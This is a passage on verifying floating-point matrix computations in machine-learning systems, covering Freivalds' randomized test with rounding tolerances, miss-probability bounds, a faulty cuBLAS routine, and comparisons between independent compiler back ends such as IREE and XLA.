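The probability of 1/2 assumes exact arithmetic, which some systems provide by converting weights and inputs to integers, as *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) explains. A floating-point library rounds, so A(Bx) and Cx usually differ slightly even when the product is correct. The checker must therefore accept differences up to some tolerance τ, so a wrong product can pass if its error is small enough.

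Ji and colleagues calculate the effect for vectors whose entries follow the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Let σ be the length of the longest row of the error matrix Δ. Then

$$P(\text{miss})\ \le\ 2\,\Phi(\tau/\sigma)-1$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

| Size of the error σ | Chance of a miss in one round | In three rounds |
|---|---|---|
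| Equal to the tolerance | At most 68% | At most 32% |
| 10 times the tolerance | At most 8% | At most 0.05% |
| 100 times the tolerance | At most 0.8% | At most 0.00005% |

A tolerance has to be large to rule out false alarms. Suppose the library multiplies two 4096 × 4096 matrices of ones in binary32, and the checker uses higher precision. Each entry of the product should be 4,096, and the standard bound allows an error of 4096 × 4096 × 2⁻²⁴ = 1 per entry. The test sums each row, weighted by the random numbers, so the tolerance for a row is about 3,300. If the library returns 0 instead of 4,096 for one entry, the formula gives a 58% chance that a round misses the error.

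Whether the test detects a bug also depends on the random vector. When the faulty cuBLAS routine multiplied two matrices of ones, each entry of the product was a sum of 8,648 terms and came out 8 too small, while the standard bound allows an error of about 4.5. Multiplying by a vector of zeros and ones adds these errors together, so the total exceeds the allowance and the test detects the bug. If the vector's entries are normally distributed, they have both signs, so the errors mostly cancel and the test would almost certainly miss the bug.

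In practice, people set the tolerance from measurements. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) uses three times the rounding error measured on the same device. In one experiment the tolerance was 6.06 × 10⁻⁴, and a corrupted product exceeded it with a difference of 2.01 × 10⁻³. Such a tolerance can cause false alarms on unusual inputs, and it can hide a bug that was already present during the measurements, because the bug would have raised the measured error.

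Row and column sums need a tolerance too. In *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026), sums with allowances for rounding located 695 of 991 faulty results from bfloat16 layers in one case and all 2,256 in another. The first version of the check took longer than running the layers twice, but a faster one added only about 26% to the running time. (Running the same library twice can reveal a passing hardware fault, but not a bug that produces the same wrong answer each time.)

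After three passed rounds, the user can say that no entry is wrong by more than 100τ, unless the draws were unlucky in a way that has a probability below one in a million. This is a usable δ for the product, but it does not prove that the product is that accurate. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) treats its own floating-point version of the test only as a diagnostic.

The test also covers only products that the library has already computed. A robustness certificate covers every image in a region, including those not yet submitted, so the checker would have to run alongside the deployed classifier, with a plan for handling failed tests. ReLU, softmax and the rest of the program need separate checks. However, the test covers the actual hardware, driver and compiled code for that one call, which none of the proofs about source code or PTX do. The checker becomes part of the trusted base, but the matrix-vector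 products it computes are simple enough to verify with a proof like LAProof's.

### Comparing independent back ends

Running the same program through two compilers checks everything below the program at once, including the operations that Freivalds' test can't handle. Besides Koonce's comparison of IREE with XLA on two MNIST networks, *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* describes nine smaller comparisons, each covering a single operation or a short combination such as convolution with max-pooling. In all nine, the losses at the second training step differed by at most two units in the last binary digit. According to *Lean 4 → MLIR → GPU*, Koonce's project has since made XLA its main compiler and kept IREE for these comparisons.

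These results are good evidence against a gross error, because two separately written compilers are unlikely to make the same mistake. But a comparison misses any fault that both sides share. If both compilers passed a multiplication to cuBLAS, for instance, the terms cuBLAS omits would be missing from both results. A comparison also misses errors smaller than the normal disagreement between the results, which was 500 times larger for Koonce's convolutional network than for his simple one. The loss averages over many examples, so an error in one may barely change it.

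Comparisons also cover only the inputs and sizes tested. Comparing TPU and CPU results would have exposed the top-k fault in XLA's TPU compiler only at a batch size that triggered it.
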